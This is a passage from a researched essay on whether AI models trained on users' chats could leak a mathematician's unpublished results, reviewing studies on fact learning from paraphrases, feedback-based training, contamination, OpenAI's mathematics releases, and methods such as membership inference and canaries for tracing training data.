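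### How many wordings a model needs

Forty thousand documents is far more than any mathematician's chat history, but simpler facts seem to need far fewer. In *Knowledge-Instruct* (2025), accuracy on facts about companies rose as researchers added paraphrases, and began to level off at about three. *User as Engram* (2026) reports that a small model answered half of the reworded questions when a fact was stored in one phrasing, and all of them when it was stored in five. That test covered only four facts, used a special method of editing the model's memory, and reused the five stored phrasings as the test questions.

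Variety matters more when the model has to use a fact instead of reciting it. In *Can a Language Model Continually Learn Facts in its Weights?*, O'Neill, Kirkby and colleagues (2026) invented facts, such as that a metal called Zorvathine melts when cooled below −10 °C. They taught some models by repeating the sentence in two formats, and others with 24 varied examples that included questions and consequences. They then asked questions such as whether a Zorvathine container could hold liquid nitrogen. Models trained on repetition could often state the fact but not apply it. After learning 20 facts in a row, they answered only 1% of questions about the earlier facts correctly, compared with 46% for models trained on varied examples.

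Training also left traces of facts that models seemed to have forgotten. When a model trained on repetition failed every question about a fact, it typically kept about 69% of the increase in log-probability that training had given to the sentence stating that fact. A model could therefore fail every question about a lemma and still be somewhat more likely to write it down. It is unknown whether a trace this faint would affect a search for a proof.

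Lee, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Knowledge Acquisition During Pre-training?*, came closer to research ideas. They took 36 documents that appeared after their models' training data ended, including 12 computer science papers, and continued the models' pretraining on them. One version of the training repeated the originals, and another added nine paraphrases of each. Other versions presented the same content as blog posts, textbook chapters and questions with answers. The team kept the amount of text equal. Some test questions asked for facts in the documents, and others required an inference that the documents did not state. A model with 7 billion parameters gave these results under conditions close to its original pretraining:

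| Text used for further training | Correct on stated facts | Correct on inferences |
|---|---|---|
| None | 34.3% | 41.3% |
| Original documents, repeated | 37.2% | 42.1% |
| Originals and nine paraphrases | 37.5% | 41.7% |
| Originals, paraphrases, blogs, textbooks and questions | 40.3% | 49.2% |
| Blogs, textbooks and questions only | 42.3% | 50.9% |

Lee and colleagues found that explaining a paper in several different ways considerably helped a model draw inferences from it, while repeating or paraphrasing the paper barely helped. The benefit of varied explanations was small in a model with 1 billion parameters and grew with size up to 32 billion, the largest they tested. If this trend continues, the largest commercial models would benefit even more.

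Companies can produce the variety themselves. *Synthetic continued pretraining* (2024) describes using a model to expand 1.3 million tokens of source text into 455 million tokens presenting the same knowledge in many ways. Training on the expanded text gave a model 80% of the improvement it would have got from being able to consult the sources. Repeatedly rephrasing the sources soon stopped helping. Lee and colleagues also found that weak models wrote useful explanations about as well as strong ones, so the expansion need not be expensive. A company that rewrote the mathematician's chats as exercises could therefore spread her idea over hundreds of examples without anyone intending to single it out.

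### Turning a user's problem into a training task

If a company used the mathematician's unproved lemma as a practice problem for reinforcement learning, the model would have to find its own proof. But it would be practising on a statement that an expert had chosen, after months of work, as the right thing to prove.

Her corrections could be worth even more. *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (2026) describes a method that learns from whatever a user types after an unsatisfactory answer. If x is the user's question, y₁, y₂ and so on are the tokens of the model's answer, and o is the user's next message, the method calculates for each token

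log p(yᵢ | x, o, y₁ … yᵢ₋₁) − log p(yᵢ | x, y₁ … yᵢ₋₁)

A token's score is positive if seeing the user's follow-up message makes the model more likely to produce that token, and negative if it makes the model less likely to. Training then moves the model towards the answer it would have given if it had seen the message first. In the paper's example, a user asked for yes or no and complained when the model added extra words, so the extra words got negative scores.

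Suppose the mathematician replies, "The usual norm loses a derivative here, so use a weighted one." The same calculation would favour any part of the answer that led towards a weighted norm. After enough such training, the model might suggest a weighted norm to a stranger with a similar problem who gave no hint of it. This is an extrapolation from a complaint about formatting, but the method treats preferences about style and mathematical ideas in the same way.

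*The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* (2025) reports that reinforcement learning from feedback in real users' conversations improved performance on reasoning and other tasks.

At least one company, the coding company Cursor, has used a related method in a product. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues explain in *Improving Composer through real-time RL* how Cursor turns users' reactions into rewards for its model Composer. Each round uses billions of tokens from users' sessions, and Cursor can release a new version as often as every five hours. In one comparison, the model's edits stayed in users' code 2.28% more often, and dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%.

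These rewards carry less information than a written correction, since they may record only that a user kept an edit. Jackson and colleagues say that the signal is noisy and that progress takes large batches, so one user's reactions on one afternoon would probably have little effect. But someone who spends a year keeping the steps of one approach and rejecting the rest would push the model in the same direction each time.

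### Reworded questions in training data

Studies of contaminated tests offer some of the best evidence on paraphrased content, because researchers can compare models trained with and without that content. In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) looked for training examples that posed the same task as a test question in different words or supplied the insight needed to solve it. They found such examples for every problem in one programming test and for 76% of the problems in another. The best standard filter removed only 6.5% of these examples. A company that filters out duplicates would therefore probably remove copies of a draft more reliably than restatements of its ideas.

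To measure the effect of these examples, the team wrote four altered versions of each of 125 questions from MuSR, a test of reasoning about long stories. They trained one copy of a model on 10,000 examples that included these 500 items, and another copy on 10,000 clean examples. They did this with three models of 7 to 9 billion parameters. After ten passes through the data, the contaminated models scored 13 to 17 percentage points higher than the clean ones on the 125 questions, and 10 to 11 points higher on other MuSR questions, for which they had seen no altered versions.

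Rewording the questions did not stop the models from learning. But most of the gain also appeared on questions whose altered versions they had not seen, so the models had mainly become better at this type of puzzle. Only about 3 to 6 points were specific to the questions they had seen in altered form. That smaller gain is more like the leak of a particular lemma, while the rest resembles the general skill a model might pick up from thousands of expert sessions. On another test, which used logic puzzles, training on altered versions gave almost no benefit and sometimes lowered the scores.

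### Reasons to doubt that one conversation matters

A single conversation is a tiny part of any large training set, and models can fail to learn rare facts. In *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition*, Gu, Lyu and colleagues (2025) mixed 320,000 invented biographies into ordinary web text. When the biographies made up 20% of the mixture, a model with 70 million parameters learned almost none of them, even after training on each one about 3,000 times. When their share rose above 30%, the model began to learn them.

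Gu and colleagues compare this to packing a knapsack. A model has limited capacity, and training uses it where it most reduces the total prediction error. Below a certain frequency, storing a biography reduces that error less than improving on common text does, so more training barely helps the model learn the biography. They found the same jump when they taught models to calculate the slope of a line, which suggests that the effect applies to methods as well as facts.

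This is only partly reassuring for the mathematician, because the threshold falls as models grow, and the largest commercial models have thousands of times more parameters than the one that failed with a 20% share. Gu and colleagues also got a model past the threshold by rewriting the biographies more compactly or using fewer of them, which made each fact more frequent. A company that selected expert mathematics and rewrote it as exercises would make her lemma more frequent in much the same way.

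A more serious objection is that the model may have become better at mathematics in general, and the results on MuSR show how large such an effect can be. An improvement after training on users' data therefore doesn't prove that any one user's idea leaked.

### One lemma in 200 sessions

Suppose the mathematician's lemma comes up in 200 sessions over a year. That is a realistic number of mentions for a model to learn from. *Why Pretraining Fails to Share Cross-Lingual Knowledge* (2026) used 200 to 300 short generated documents about each of its invented entities to imitate how facts appear in real text, although earlier work had found five versions of a fact to be enough.

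Her sessions would also differ in useful ways. In one she states the lemma, in another she tests it on a computer, and in others she asks for a counterexample, explains it to a coauthor or uses it to prove something else. These sessions resemble the blog posts and questions that worked for Lee and colleagues much more than the paraphrases that didn't work. But the early sessions may contain a false version of the lemma, and many of the others may mention it only in passing.

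Much then depends on how many of the sessions the company uses. Spiesberger and colleagues used four altered versions of each question per 10,000 training examples. If all 200 sessions went into a post-training set of a million examples, the rate would be two per 10,000, half the rate in that study. If the company chose half of all expert mathematics sessions, the rate would be about one per 10,000. If it took a random 1% of conversations, about two of her sessions would be included, a rate 200 times lower than the study's. In pretraining, 200 sessions of 5,000 words each would make up one ten-millionth of a ten-trillion-word dataset.

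The doubters are probably right that the model would learn nothing usable about her lemma if post-training included only two sessions, or if all 200 were a tiny part of the pretraining data. With 100 or more varied sessions in post-training, it seems realistic that the model would become more likely to try the lemma on a suitable problem. The effect might be too small to notice in a chat but still matter across 10,000 agents. Rewriting the sessions as exercises, or training on them several times, would increase it. This estimate relies on experiments with much smaller models and much simpler facts, so it could be too high or too low.

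### An experiment that would decide the matter

A laboratory could settle the question by training two copies of one model on data that differ only in which lemmas they cover. It would need perhaps 100 lemmas that the original model could not have seen. Mathematicians might provide unpublished ones, or reconstruct their working sessions for results that appeared after the model's training data ended. One copy would train on sessions about half of the lemmas and the other on sessions about the rest, so that exactly one copy had seen each lemma.

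Both copies would then attempt problems that each lemma helps to solve, without any mention of the lemma. The researchers would count how often a copy tried the lemma, even in attempts that failed, since a small rise in that rate is what would help a large group of agents. A third copy should train on the same sessions with the lemma taken out and everything else left in. The leak would then be

P(tries the lemma | full sessions) − P(tries the lemma | sessions without it)

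This difference excludes whatever the model gained from general practice. Repeating the experiment with one, 20 and 200 sessions per lemma would show how much exposure it takes, and running it in both pretraining and post-training would show how much the training stage matters.

Existing studies cover parts of this design. Spiesberger and colleagues compared clean and contaminated copies of a model, but they used puzzles. Lee and colleagues used new research papers, but they asked questions about the papers instead of setting problems that required the papers' ideas. Neither team used real research conversations. An AI company could run the full experiment on sessions from users who agreed to take part, selecting and rewriting them as it does other users' sessions.

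## Whether models can reach unpublished results from public work alone

A model that has never seen the mathematician's drafts could still prove her theorem before she publishes it. The papers she builds on are public, and a strong enough model might take the same next step after reading them. Researchers have tested this ability by asking models to predict the results of studies and by giving them problems with no published solution.

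### Predicting the results of experiments

*Large language models surpass human experts in predicting neuroscience results* (Luo, Rechardt and colleagues, 2024) introduced BrainBench, a test made of 200 pairs of abstracts. Each pair had a recent abstract from the *Journal of Neuroscience* and a copy with the findings changed but still coherent. Test-takers had to pick the real abstract, so guessing would score 50%.

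The models did not answer in words. The team calculated the perplexity of each version, which measures how surprising a text of n tokens is to a model:

perplexity = exp( −[log p(w₁) + log p(w₂ | w₁) + … + log p(wₙ | w₁ … wₙ₋₁)] / n )

Perplexity is the exponential of the average per-token loss, which pretraining reduces. The version with the lower perplexity counted as the model's choice. On average, the models chose correctly 81.4% of the time, compared with 63.4% for 171 neuroscience experts. Even experts who rated themselves in the top fifth for knowledge of an item's topic reached 66.2%. The models did much worse when they saw only the sentences about the findings, so they must have been using the background and methods too.

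A model could also have scored well because it had read the real abstracts in training. Luo and colleagues checked for this with a common measure of memorization, which compares a passage's perplexity with how far an ordinary compression program can shrink it. The Gettysburg Address showed signs of memorization, but the BrainBench abstracts did not. However, the team knew exactly what some of the models had been trained on, and for those models, scientific articles got much the same scores whether or not they were in the training data. The measure therefore can't reliably detect an article that a model has seen once.

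Two other facts are more convincing. The models with known training data had not trained on the BrainBench abstracts, but they also beat the experts. And the models did no better on studies from early 2023 than on later ones from that year, even though preprints of the early studies were more likely to be in the training data.

The guard against memorization seems to work, but BrainBench is much easier than making a discovery. Researchers had already designed each experiment and written the abstract knowing the result, so the wording of the background may have hinted at it. *Beyond Human-Like Processing* (2024) reports that models trained on reversed text also excelled at BrainBench. This suggests that the models learned which methods tend to go with which findings, and didn't need to reason as a neuroscientist would.

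### Predicting which idea will work

In *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, Wen, Si and colleagues (2025) set a harder task. The model was given two ideas for the same goal, such as two ways of getting round a chatbot's safeguards, and had to predict which would do better on a set of standard tests. The team took the ideas and outcomes from AI conference papers and described each idea without its results. They fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on 6,000 older pairs, gave it a tool that found and summarised related papers, and tested it on 1,585 newer pairs.

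The finished system was right 77% of the time. GPT-4.1 without fine-tuning was right about 52% of the time, and OpenAI's reasoning model o3 did no better than guessing. The team also recruited 25 specialists, five for each topic, to judge 45 pairs about language processing. The specialists' majority vote was right on 22 pairs, and the system was right on 29. The best specialists for each topic, picked with hindsight, got 27 right between them, two fewer than the system.

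The test relied mainly on dates to prevent the model from having already seen the results. Every test pair included at least one idea published after 1 June 2024, when GPT-4.1's knowledge officially ends, and the search tool could find only papers from before then. But the official cut-off may not cover everything added in post-training, and OpenAI didn't release GPT-4.1 until April 2025, so newer papers or users' conversations about unfinished ones could have entered its training in between. However, GPT-4.1 did little better than guessing before it was fine-tuned on old papers, which would be odd if it had already learned the outcomes.

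Wen and colleagues also ran a small test on unpublished work. Another team had collected 35 new ideas for prompting language models, half from human experts and half from an AI agent, and had paid researchers to try them out, which took an average of 103 hours per idea. Neither the ideas nor the results were online. Excluding ties left 33 pairs, each with a new idea and an existing method. The system was right on 21 of them (63.6%).

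This is the cleanest of their tests, but it's weak evidence. Coin tosses would get at least 21 out of 33 right about 8% of the time. A forecaster could also beat 50% by always predicting the same outcome, if most of the new ideas lost to the existing methods or most won.

*Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026) extends the approach to models with only 8 billion parameters. Its 11,488 pairs come from 724 public leaderboards, which rank methods by their scores on standard tests. The outcomes are objective but public, so this kind of test again works only if the models have no access to anything that reveals them.

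In all these tests, someone has to supply the two ideas, so a model that forecasts well may not be good at making discoveries. Forecasting does save time in a search. The mathematician's private record is valuable partly because it shows which approaches failed, and a model that could predict those failures from published papers would gain less from her chats.

### Solving problems whose solutions were private

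A challenge called First Proof came much closer to testing anticipation directly. In February 2026, eleven mathematicians released ten research questions from their own work, and entrants had a week to solve them with AI. Harvey (2026) explained in *OpenAI Just Solved 5 of 10 ‘Impossible’ Math Problems* that the mathematicians already had the answers but had not published them. They chose questions unlikely to have appeared in training data. According to Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026), the models solved more than half of the questions, with varying levels of autonomy.

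OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) reports that at least a couple of the problems had been open for years before their authors solved them. OpenAI ran an internal model on all ten problems with some expert feedback, so its results may overstate what the model could do alone.

The questions also helped First Proof's entrants, who knew from them which lemmas to prove and that proofs existed. The mathematician's rivals normally wouldn't know either. An unpublished proof is kept out of public text, but it could still be in conversation data if one of the authors worked it out with a chatbot. Nobody has suggested that this happened, but a test of anticipation would ideally use problems whose authors had kept them away from AI tools.

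### The 722 manuscripts

OpenAI provided much more evidence on 6 October 2026, when it published 722 manuscripts by the internal model that had solved Navier–Stokes. *OpenAI maths release* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company gave the model about 4,000 problems and that the papers fall into 372 families of results. Nearly every paper came from one prompt to one agent. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* estimates that the average result took as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT Pro.

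*On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that OpenAI counts 63% of the 372 problems as fully solved and another 27% as solved in special cases. 42% came with complete Lean proofs. Only 78 of the results were counterexamples, so the model mostly proved general statements. OpenAI had by then withdrawn three proofs and repaired 14.

Leech and colleagues estimate very roughly that an average result costs between $100 and $1,000. At these prices, a company can try thousands of problems without needing to know who else is working on them. The Navier–Stokes effort, by contrast, cost millions and concentrated on one problem.

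OpenAI's solutions show how a model can apply a published idea in a distant area. The mathematician Roman Sauer has a favourite trick, which replaces a manifold (a kind of curved space) with a related object from ergodic theory, the study of how systems behave over long periods. He had used it in a paper with Sabine Braun, and Hannah Alpert had extended that work. In Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), Sauer wrote that the trick and both papers now appear in OpenAI's solutions to two problems that "could not be farther apart". If he had been privately drafting a solution to either problem, he might reasonably have suspected a leak when he found his own unusual trick in OpenAI's proof, even though the model could have learned it from his publications.

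Finding a result in an old paper can also be mistaken for leaking a researcher's unpublished work. In October 2025, some OpenAI researchers announced mathematical breakthroughs by GPT-5 and faced a backlash, according to eWeek's *OpenAI’s Model Solves 80-Year-Old Math Problem*. GPT-5 had found existing solutions to problems posed by Paul Erdős. A researcher who had privately solved one of those problems, unaware of the old paper, might have thought GPT-5 learned the solution from training on her chats.

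### How many coincidences to expect

The October release makes it possible to estimate how often a company would overlap with private research by chance. Suppose that, when OpenAI ran its model, private teams were close to solving 100 of the 4,000 problems. If the model had an average chance of success on each, the expected number of overlaps is

100 × 372/4,000 = 100 × 0.093 ≈ 9

About nine teams would then find that OpenAI had solved or made progress on their problem, without any leak. If the successes were independent, the chance of no overlap would be less than one in 10,000. The other 91 teams would have nothing to report, so someone who heard only from the nine would see a striking pattern.

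The figure of 100 is invented because nobody knows how many private projects were near completion. With ten such projects, we would expect about one overlap. The rate is also debatable, and other reasonable rates give quite different totals.

| Basis for the rate | Rate | Expected overlaps among 100 projects |
|---|---|---|
| Any solution or progress | 9.3% | 9 |
| Full solutions only | 5.9% | 6 |
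| The "top 500" open problems, as AI systems rank them | At least 18% | At least 18 |
| The success rate in an earlier OpenAI announcement | 45% | 45 |

The last two rows use figures from Leech and colleagues, who count apparent proofs for 90 of those 500 problems. The 45% presumably comes from a different selection of problems, so the answer depends a lot on which problems a company decides to try.

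Using the average rate probably makes the estimate too low, because when people are about to solve a problem, someone has usually just published a new method or proved a related result that would help a model too. The modest computing budget also lowers the estimate, since a company that spent more than three hours on each problem would presumably solve more of them.

Other assumptions make the estimate too high. A team working on a full theorem loses little if the model proves a minor special case, so some of the nine overlaps would not be scoops. Some teams that believe they are close will turn out to be wrong, or to have proved something different from the published question. The estimate also applies only to private projects on problems that OpenAI posed, and most research projects are probably on questions that never appear in a list of open problems.

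The 9% rate may itself include leaks, because the model it comes from may have trained on researchers' conversations. If all 100 private projects were among the 372 successes, and the model succeeded on them only because of leaked drafts, it would still have made progress on 272 of the other 3,900 problems, or 7%. Applying that rate to the 100 projects gives seven innocent overlaps instead of nine, so the estimate changes little even if leaks were common on these projects. It would fail only if leaks had also helped with a large share of the problems that nobody was close to solving.

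The model's speed makes its overlaps with researchers' unpublished work more noticeable. According to OpenAI's *Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence*, the model had resolved more than 100 long-standing problems by 21 September, 24 days after its training began. When a company publishes hundreds of results on one day, all the overlaps appear at once, whereas cases of human rivals scooping one another are spread over years and many institutions. The affected researchers may also all have accounts with the company.

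### Simultaneous discovery before AI

Researchers were scooping each other by coincidence long before AI. In 1922 the sociologists William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas listed 148 inventions and discoveries that two or more people had made independently. Robert Merton, who founded the sociology of science, reported in 1961 that he and Elinor Barber had examined 264 such cases. Of these, 179 had two discoverers and 85 had three or more.

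Merton argued that independent discovery by several people is the normal pattern. Once a field has the necessary knowledge and agrees on which problems are worth solving, more than one person is likely to solve them. He thought that even discoveries credited to one person had often been pursued by others, who dropped their work when they saw the published result. If he was right, historical lists of simultaneous discoveries leave many out.

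The lists include only the coincidences, not the failed attempts or the discoveries that nobody else was close to making. They therefore show that independent discovery is common, but not how likely any particular result is to have a second discoverer. Historians also disagree about when two discoveries count as the same. OpenAI's figure of about 4,000 attempts is valuable partly because it allows successes to be compared with total attempts, at least for one model.

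People who reach the same result independently can also use the same method. In 1896 Jacques Hadamard and Charles-Jean de la Vallée Poussin independently proved the prime number theorem, which states that the number of primes up to x is approximately x / log x. Both used a strategy that Bernhard Riemann had published in 1859, which links the primes to the zeros of a function now named after him, and both supplied the same missing step by proving that the function has no zeros on a particular line. Someone unaware of Riemann's paper might have thought that one of them had seen the other's draft.

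### The programme that both Navier–Stokes teams could read

Published work by Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa played a similar role in the Navier–Stokes case. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* traces that work to Martínez-Zoroa's 2021 doctoral dissertation. At the time, most researchers in the area used computers to find approximate blowups and then proved that an exact one was nearby. Martínez-Zoroa developed a method that needed no computer, and by 2023 he and Córdoba had used it to prove blowup for the Euler equations with a rough force.

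Each layer of ripples that the method adds to the flow is a well-behaved solution with a smooth force. The trouble comes from adding up infinitely many forces. In a simplified version, suppose the force for layer k has size aₖ and varies at frequency λₖ, which grows rapidly from one layer to the next. Each derivative multiplies the size by about λₖ, so the mth derivative of the total force is at most about

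a₁λ₁ᵐ + a₂λ₂ᵐ + a₃λ₃ᵐ + …

The force is smooth if this sum is finite for every m. Suppose the frequencies double with each layer and aₖ = λₖ⁻³. The sum is then finite for m = 2 but infinite for m = 3, so this bound guarantees only two derivatives. It guarantees smoothness only if the sizes shrink faster than every negative power of the frequency, but the layers must still produce infinite speed.

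The published papers still lacked one step, a cascade of layers in which the remaining forces cancelled or shrank fast enough to leave a smooth total. Quanta Magazine reports that both AI-assisted teams appear to have succeeded at this step.

The shared source makes several similarities unsurprising. Two teams that started from these papers would both use layers, need a force and try to make it smooth. They would probably also test the method on the same easier equations before attempting Navier–Stokes. Buckmaster and Alpöge had reached an unverified proof for an easier version of Navier–Stokes, so they were following the same path towards the prize problem. The founders of this approach may have been following it too, and one of them, Martínez-Zoroa, told the magazine, "It would have been nice to do this ourselves."

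Buckmaster's observation that almost nobody else was taking this route is still some evidence against independent discovery. But OpenAI's choice of an unfashionable method at the same time is less surprising than it would have been from a small group of human fluid dynamicists. Its agents had no careers invested in the dominant approach, and there were enough of them to pursue several approaches at once.

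A published programme explains why two teams share a plan much better than why they share a detail. The papers did not contain the step to smooth forces. If both teams had made that step with the same odd choice of layers, the papers alone would explain the match less well, unless the mathematics leaves little choice.

### Why general ability doesn't clear a particular result

The October results make it believable that OpenAI's model solved Navier–Stokes from public papers, but they don't show that it did. Success on other problems doesn't rule out that the model had access to unpublished work on this one.

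An overlap can be evidence of a leak even when chance overlaps are common. Suppose the model has a 9.3% chance of solving a researcher's problem from public work alone, and a 50% chance if it has also trained on her drafts. Seeing it solve the problem should multiply the odds of a leak by about 0.5/0.093, or 5.4. If the probability of a leak was 1% beforehand, it rises to about 5%. The 50% and the 1% are invented, but an overlap is clearly weaker evidence of a leak when the model can solve more problems from public work alone.

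A stronger model is more likely to find a proof by itself, but it can also do more with a small hint, so its ability does not rule out leakage. The model might have solved many of the roughly 3,600 problems on which the October run made no published progress if it had known which method to try. Private data would make the most difference on problems like these, where the model needs only a little help.

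The October results aren't a clean comparison either, because the model that produced them also produced the Navier–Stokes proof. If training on conversations helped with one result, it may have helped with others. OpenAI has also published the prompts for only ten of the results, so outsiders can't check whether the other prompts contained hints.

OpenAI could measure how much conversation data contributed by training a second copy of the model without it and giving both copies the same 4,000 problems. If the second copy also made progress on about 9%, conversation data would have contributed little to the October results as a whole. This test would still leave some doubt about any single theorem, since a copy can fail through bad luck or succeed by a different proof.

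## How anyone could tell where a result came from

A company may have used a customer's draft for one of its model's proofs even if the model can prove hundreds of theorems from public papers. An investigator can compare the proof with the draft, search the company's records, test the model, or retrain it without the draft. Most of these methods require the company's help, and some of the best-known tests give much weaker evidence than they seem to.

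### What a resemblance is worth

Suppose a model's proof resembles the mathematician's unpublished draft. Bayes' rule tells her how much more suspicious to become:

odds of leakage afterwards = odds before × P(resemblance | leakage) / P(resemblance | no leakage)

Leakage here means any route by which a researcher's private work reached the model's proof, including a staff member looking it up. If her draft leaked, the proof may be almost certain to use the same method. But a shared method is weak evidence of a leak if the model would probably have chosen that method anyway.

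Suppose she starts with a 1% probability of leakage, which is odds of 1 to 99. All the figures in this table are invented.

| What the proof shares with her draft | How many times likelier under leakage | Probability of leakage |
|---|---|---|
| Notation that both took from the same paper | 1 | 1% |
| A similar method | 3 | 3% |
| An odd choice that the mathematics didn't require | 50 | 34% |
| A private error | 1,000 | 91% |

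For the private error, the odds become 1,000 to 99, or about 10 to 1. Two reasonable people can also disagree about the same pair of proofs because they started with different estimates. Someone who began at 10%, for example, would reach 25% after seeing the similar method.

Andreas Thom's complaint is mostly that OpenAI's model used a method similar to his. According to Notebookcheck's *Plainly dishonest* (2026), most researchers trying to build a non-sofic group favoured techniques based on quantum games, so he was surprised that the model took the route he had developed with Gabor Kun. The match is stronger evidence of a leak because fewer researchers favoured that route, but it is much weaker evidence if the model could have read about the route in the pair's earlier papers.

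An error in a researcher's unpublished draft is better evidence because there is no mathematical reason for anyone else to make it. The error has to be unusual, though, since many people drop the same minus sign. The researcher also has to have made it herself, because if an AI assistant introduced it into her draft, a later model from the same company might make it again without having seen the draft.

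Formal verification removes much of the evidence that a proof was copied. A proof that Lean accepts can't contain a false step, so a copied error would appear only in the agents' earlier attempts. The finished proof can still contain harmless copied oddities, such as an exponent of 17 where any number above 5 would work, or an assumption that the argument never uses.

Anyone who looks hard enough for matches between a result and an unpublished draft will find some. OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof runs to 166 pages (Popular AI, 2026, *OpenAI says AI solved a $1 million math problem*). If a paper of that length contains 200 arbitrary choices, and each has a 1% chance of matching a draft by accident, we should expect two accidental matches. An investigator also can't simply multiply the likelihood ratios for several matches together, because the matches may not be independent. A shared method and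 shared notation may both come from the same published paper, in which case they should count as one match.

Differences between proofs, including those OpenAI cited in its defence, are also evidence against a leak. Suppose a leaked idea leads to a very different proof half the time, and independent work does so 90% of the time. A very different proof then lowers a 1% suspicion of a leak only to about 0.6%.

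### Searching the company's records

Access logs are the best evidence of whether staff looked up a researcher's conversations, but they may not record every kind of access. A log of what staff opened through the normal tools may omit a bulk export that an engineer made for another purpose.

To check whether a model was trained on a draft, the company can search its training sets for long passages or unusual formulas from the draft. Short phrases are not enough, because many also appear in other texts. Duan, Suri and colleagues (2024), in *Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?*, found that on average 39% of the seven-word sequences in scientific preprints that a model had not trained on also appeared somewhere in its training data. The company should also search for passages with similar meanings, in case someone has rewritten the text.

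Finding the draft in the model's training data does not show that it affected the proof. Not finding it is informative only if the search would have found it had it been there. An examiner can test the search by hiding, say, 100 altered copies of the draft in a duplicate of the training set and counting how many it finds. The search must also cover the training data of any earlier model that wrote training examples for the new one.

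### Testing whether a model trained on a text

Membership inference seems to let people test whether a text was in a model's training data without the company's help, because it needs only the text and access to the model. Models tend to predict text from their training data slightly better than similar text that wasn't in it. In *Membership Inference Attacks Against Machine Learning Models* (2016), Shokri, Stronati and colleagues trained a second program to recognise such differences, and it worked on classifiers built with commercial services from Google and Amazon.

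Large language models are much harder to test. Duan and colleagues tried five methods of detecting whether a text was in a model's training data, on models with up to 12 billion parameters. On the scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, no method scored above 0.56 on scientific preprints or above 0.53 on mathematics exercises. Most texts had appeared about once in training, among a huge number of others, and much of the "unseen" text overlapped with text that had been used in training.

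Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025), in *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, checked whether a test that used far more computation would do better. They trained over 4,000 models, with 10 million to 1 billion parameters, on different random selections of web text. For any one text, they could then compare the behavior of models trained with and without it, and judge which group the target model resembled. Under typical training conditions, the best score was still just under 0.7.

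Training repeatedly on the same data made the test more accurate. For a model with 140 million parameters, the score rose from 0.57 after one pass to 0.80 after ten. A draft in a small post-training set that the company trains on several times should therefore be easier to detect than one in the pretraining data.

The test's average score is a poor guide to how far to trust its verdict on one draft. For many texts, the verdict could flip if the team changed only the random order of the training data. Of the 1,000 texts the test flagged most strongly in one model, 713 had been in the training data and 287 had not. Half of the candidate texts were training texts, so a strong flag multiplied the odds that a text had been used in training by 713/287, or about 2.5. If the mathematician thought there was a 1% chance that the company had trained on her draft, a flag like this would raise it to about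 2.4%.

A researcher could learn more by testing all her sessions together. In *Scaling Up Membership Inference*, Puerto, Gubri and colleagues (2024) combined the scores of many paragraphs to judge whether a document or a whole collection was in the training data. They argued that membership inference works on large models only when the tester pools several documents. Someone with 200 sessions might have enough text to do this.

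However, Zhang, Das and colleagues (2024) argue in *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained* that no such test can support an accusation against a commercial model. The mathematician would have to show that the company's model would rarely score this way if it had not been trained on her draft. Calculating how rarely would require retraining the model without the draft, which she can't do, and she doesn't know what else was in the data.

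The usual substitute is to compare the draft with texts that the model certainly wasn't trained on, but they have to be the same kind of text. Articles written after the model's training ended mention newer events, so a test may detect the difference in dates rather than whether the model trained on the draft. Drafts that she never uploaded may be rougher than those she did, and a model may assign a higher probability to polished prose whether or not it trained on it.

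Publication also makes a result's source harder to identify, because a model can learn the result from what other people write about it. Zhang and colleagues illustrate this with Harry Potter. Suppose J. K. Rowling had picked her hero's name at random, and "Leo Osborne" had been just as likely. A model that had never trained on the novels would still assign a higher probability to the text with "Harry Potter" in it, because the name also appears in encyclopedias and reviews. An unpublished lemma mostly avoids this problem because nobody else has written about it. Once the researcher posts her paper, newer models may learn the lemma from other people's writing, so she would have to test a version trained before then.

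Near-copies can cause both false positives and false negatives in tests of whether a text was in a model's training data. In *On the Discredibility of Membership Inference Attacks*, Rezaei and Liu (2022) found that tests often flagged items that merely resembled training data, and described how a defendant could use this to discredit an expert witness in court. Duan and colleagues found that changing a tiny fraction of a training text could make their tests classify it as unseen. A similar lemma in a published paper might therefore lead to a false accusation, and a light revision might hide real use of a researcher's draft.

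### Marking a draft in advance

A canary solves the comparison problem if the researcher plans ahead. Before uploading her draft, the mathematician picks a string at random from a long list, puts it in the draft, and gives the list and her choice to somebody both sides would trust. Later she ranks every string on the list by how probable the model considers it. If the model didn't train on the draft, or on anything derived from it, her string is equally likely to land anywhere in the ranking. For a list of N strings, the chance that hers lands in the top k by luck is therefore at most

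k / N

With a list of 1,000 strings, the chance of a string ranking in the top ten by coincidence is at most 1%. Calculating this doesn't require retraining a model, because she made the random choice herself. Exposure, the measure used in the experiments with planted numbers, converts directly into the same kind of figure, with 10 bits meaning a place in the top 1 in 1,024.

Chat products don't normally report how probable a model finds a user's text, so she may need the company's help with the ranking. A privacy filter might also remove a nine-digit number because it looks like an account number. An invented word would be safer, and it could be repeated naturally as the name of a function used throughout the draft. A string that occurs once often leaves no measurable trace, so failing to detect the canary is only weak evidence that the company didn't train on her text. Detecting it proves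 that the company did, but not that the text helped with the proof.

She could get closer to that by hiding the random choice in the mathematics. Suppose her argument works with any sufficiently large exponent, and she draws 1,637 at random from the numbers between 1,000 and 1,999. If the company's proof were independent of hers, the chance of it having 1,637 in the same place would be at most about one in 1,000. This figure comes from the random draw, whereas the earlier one was invented. A capable model might well replace 1,637 with a tidier number, so its absence would be only weak evidence that the proof was independent.

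Zhang and colleagues also recommend watermarks, which software adds by slightly favouring certain words according to a secret key. Tests can detect training on watermarked text even when only 5% of the model's training text carried the mark. That may help a newspaper with a large archive, but one person's drafts make up a far smaller share of a commercial training set. It would also be sound evidence if a short prompt made the model produce a long, unusual passage from the drafts, but models rarely repeat text that appeared only once in their training data.

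### Tracing a proof back through the training data

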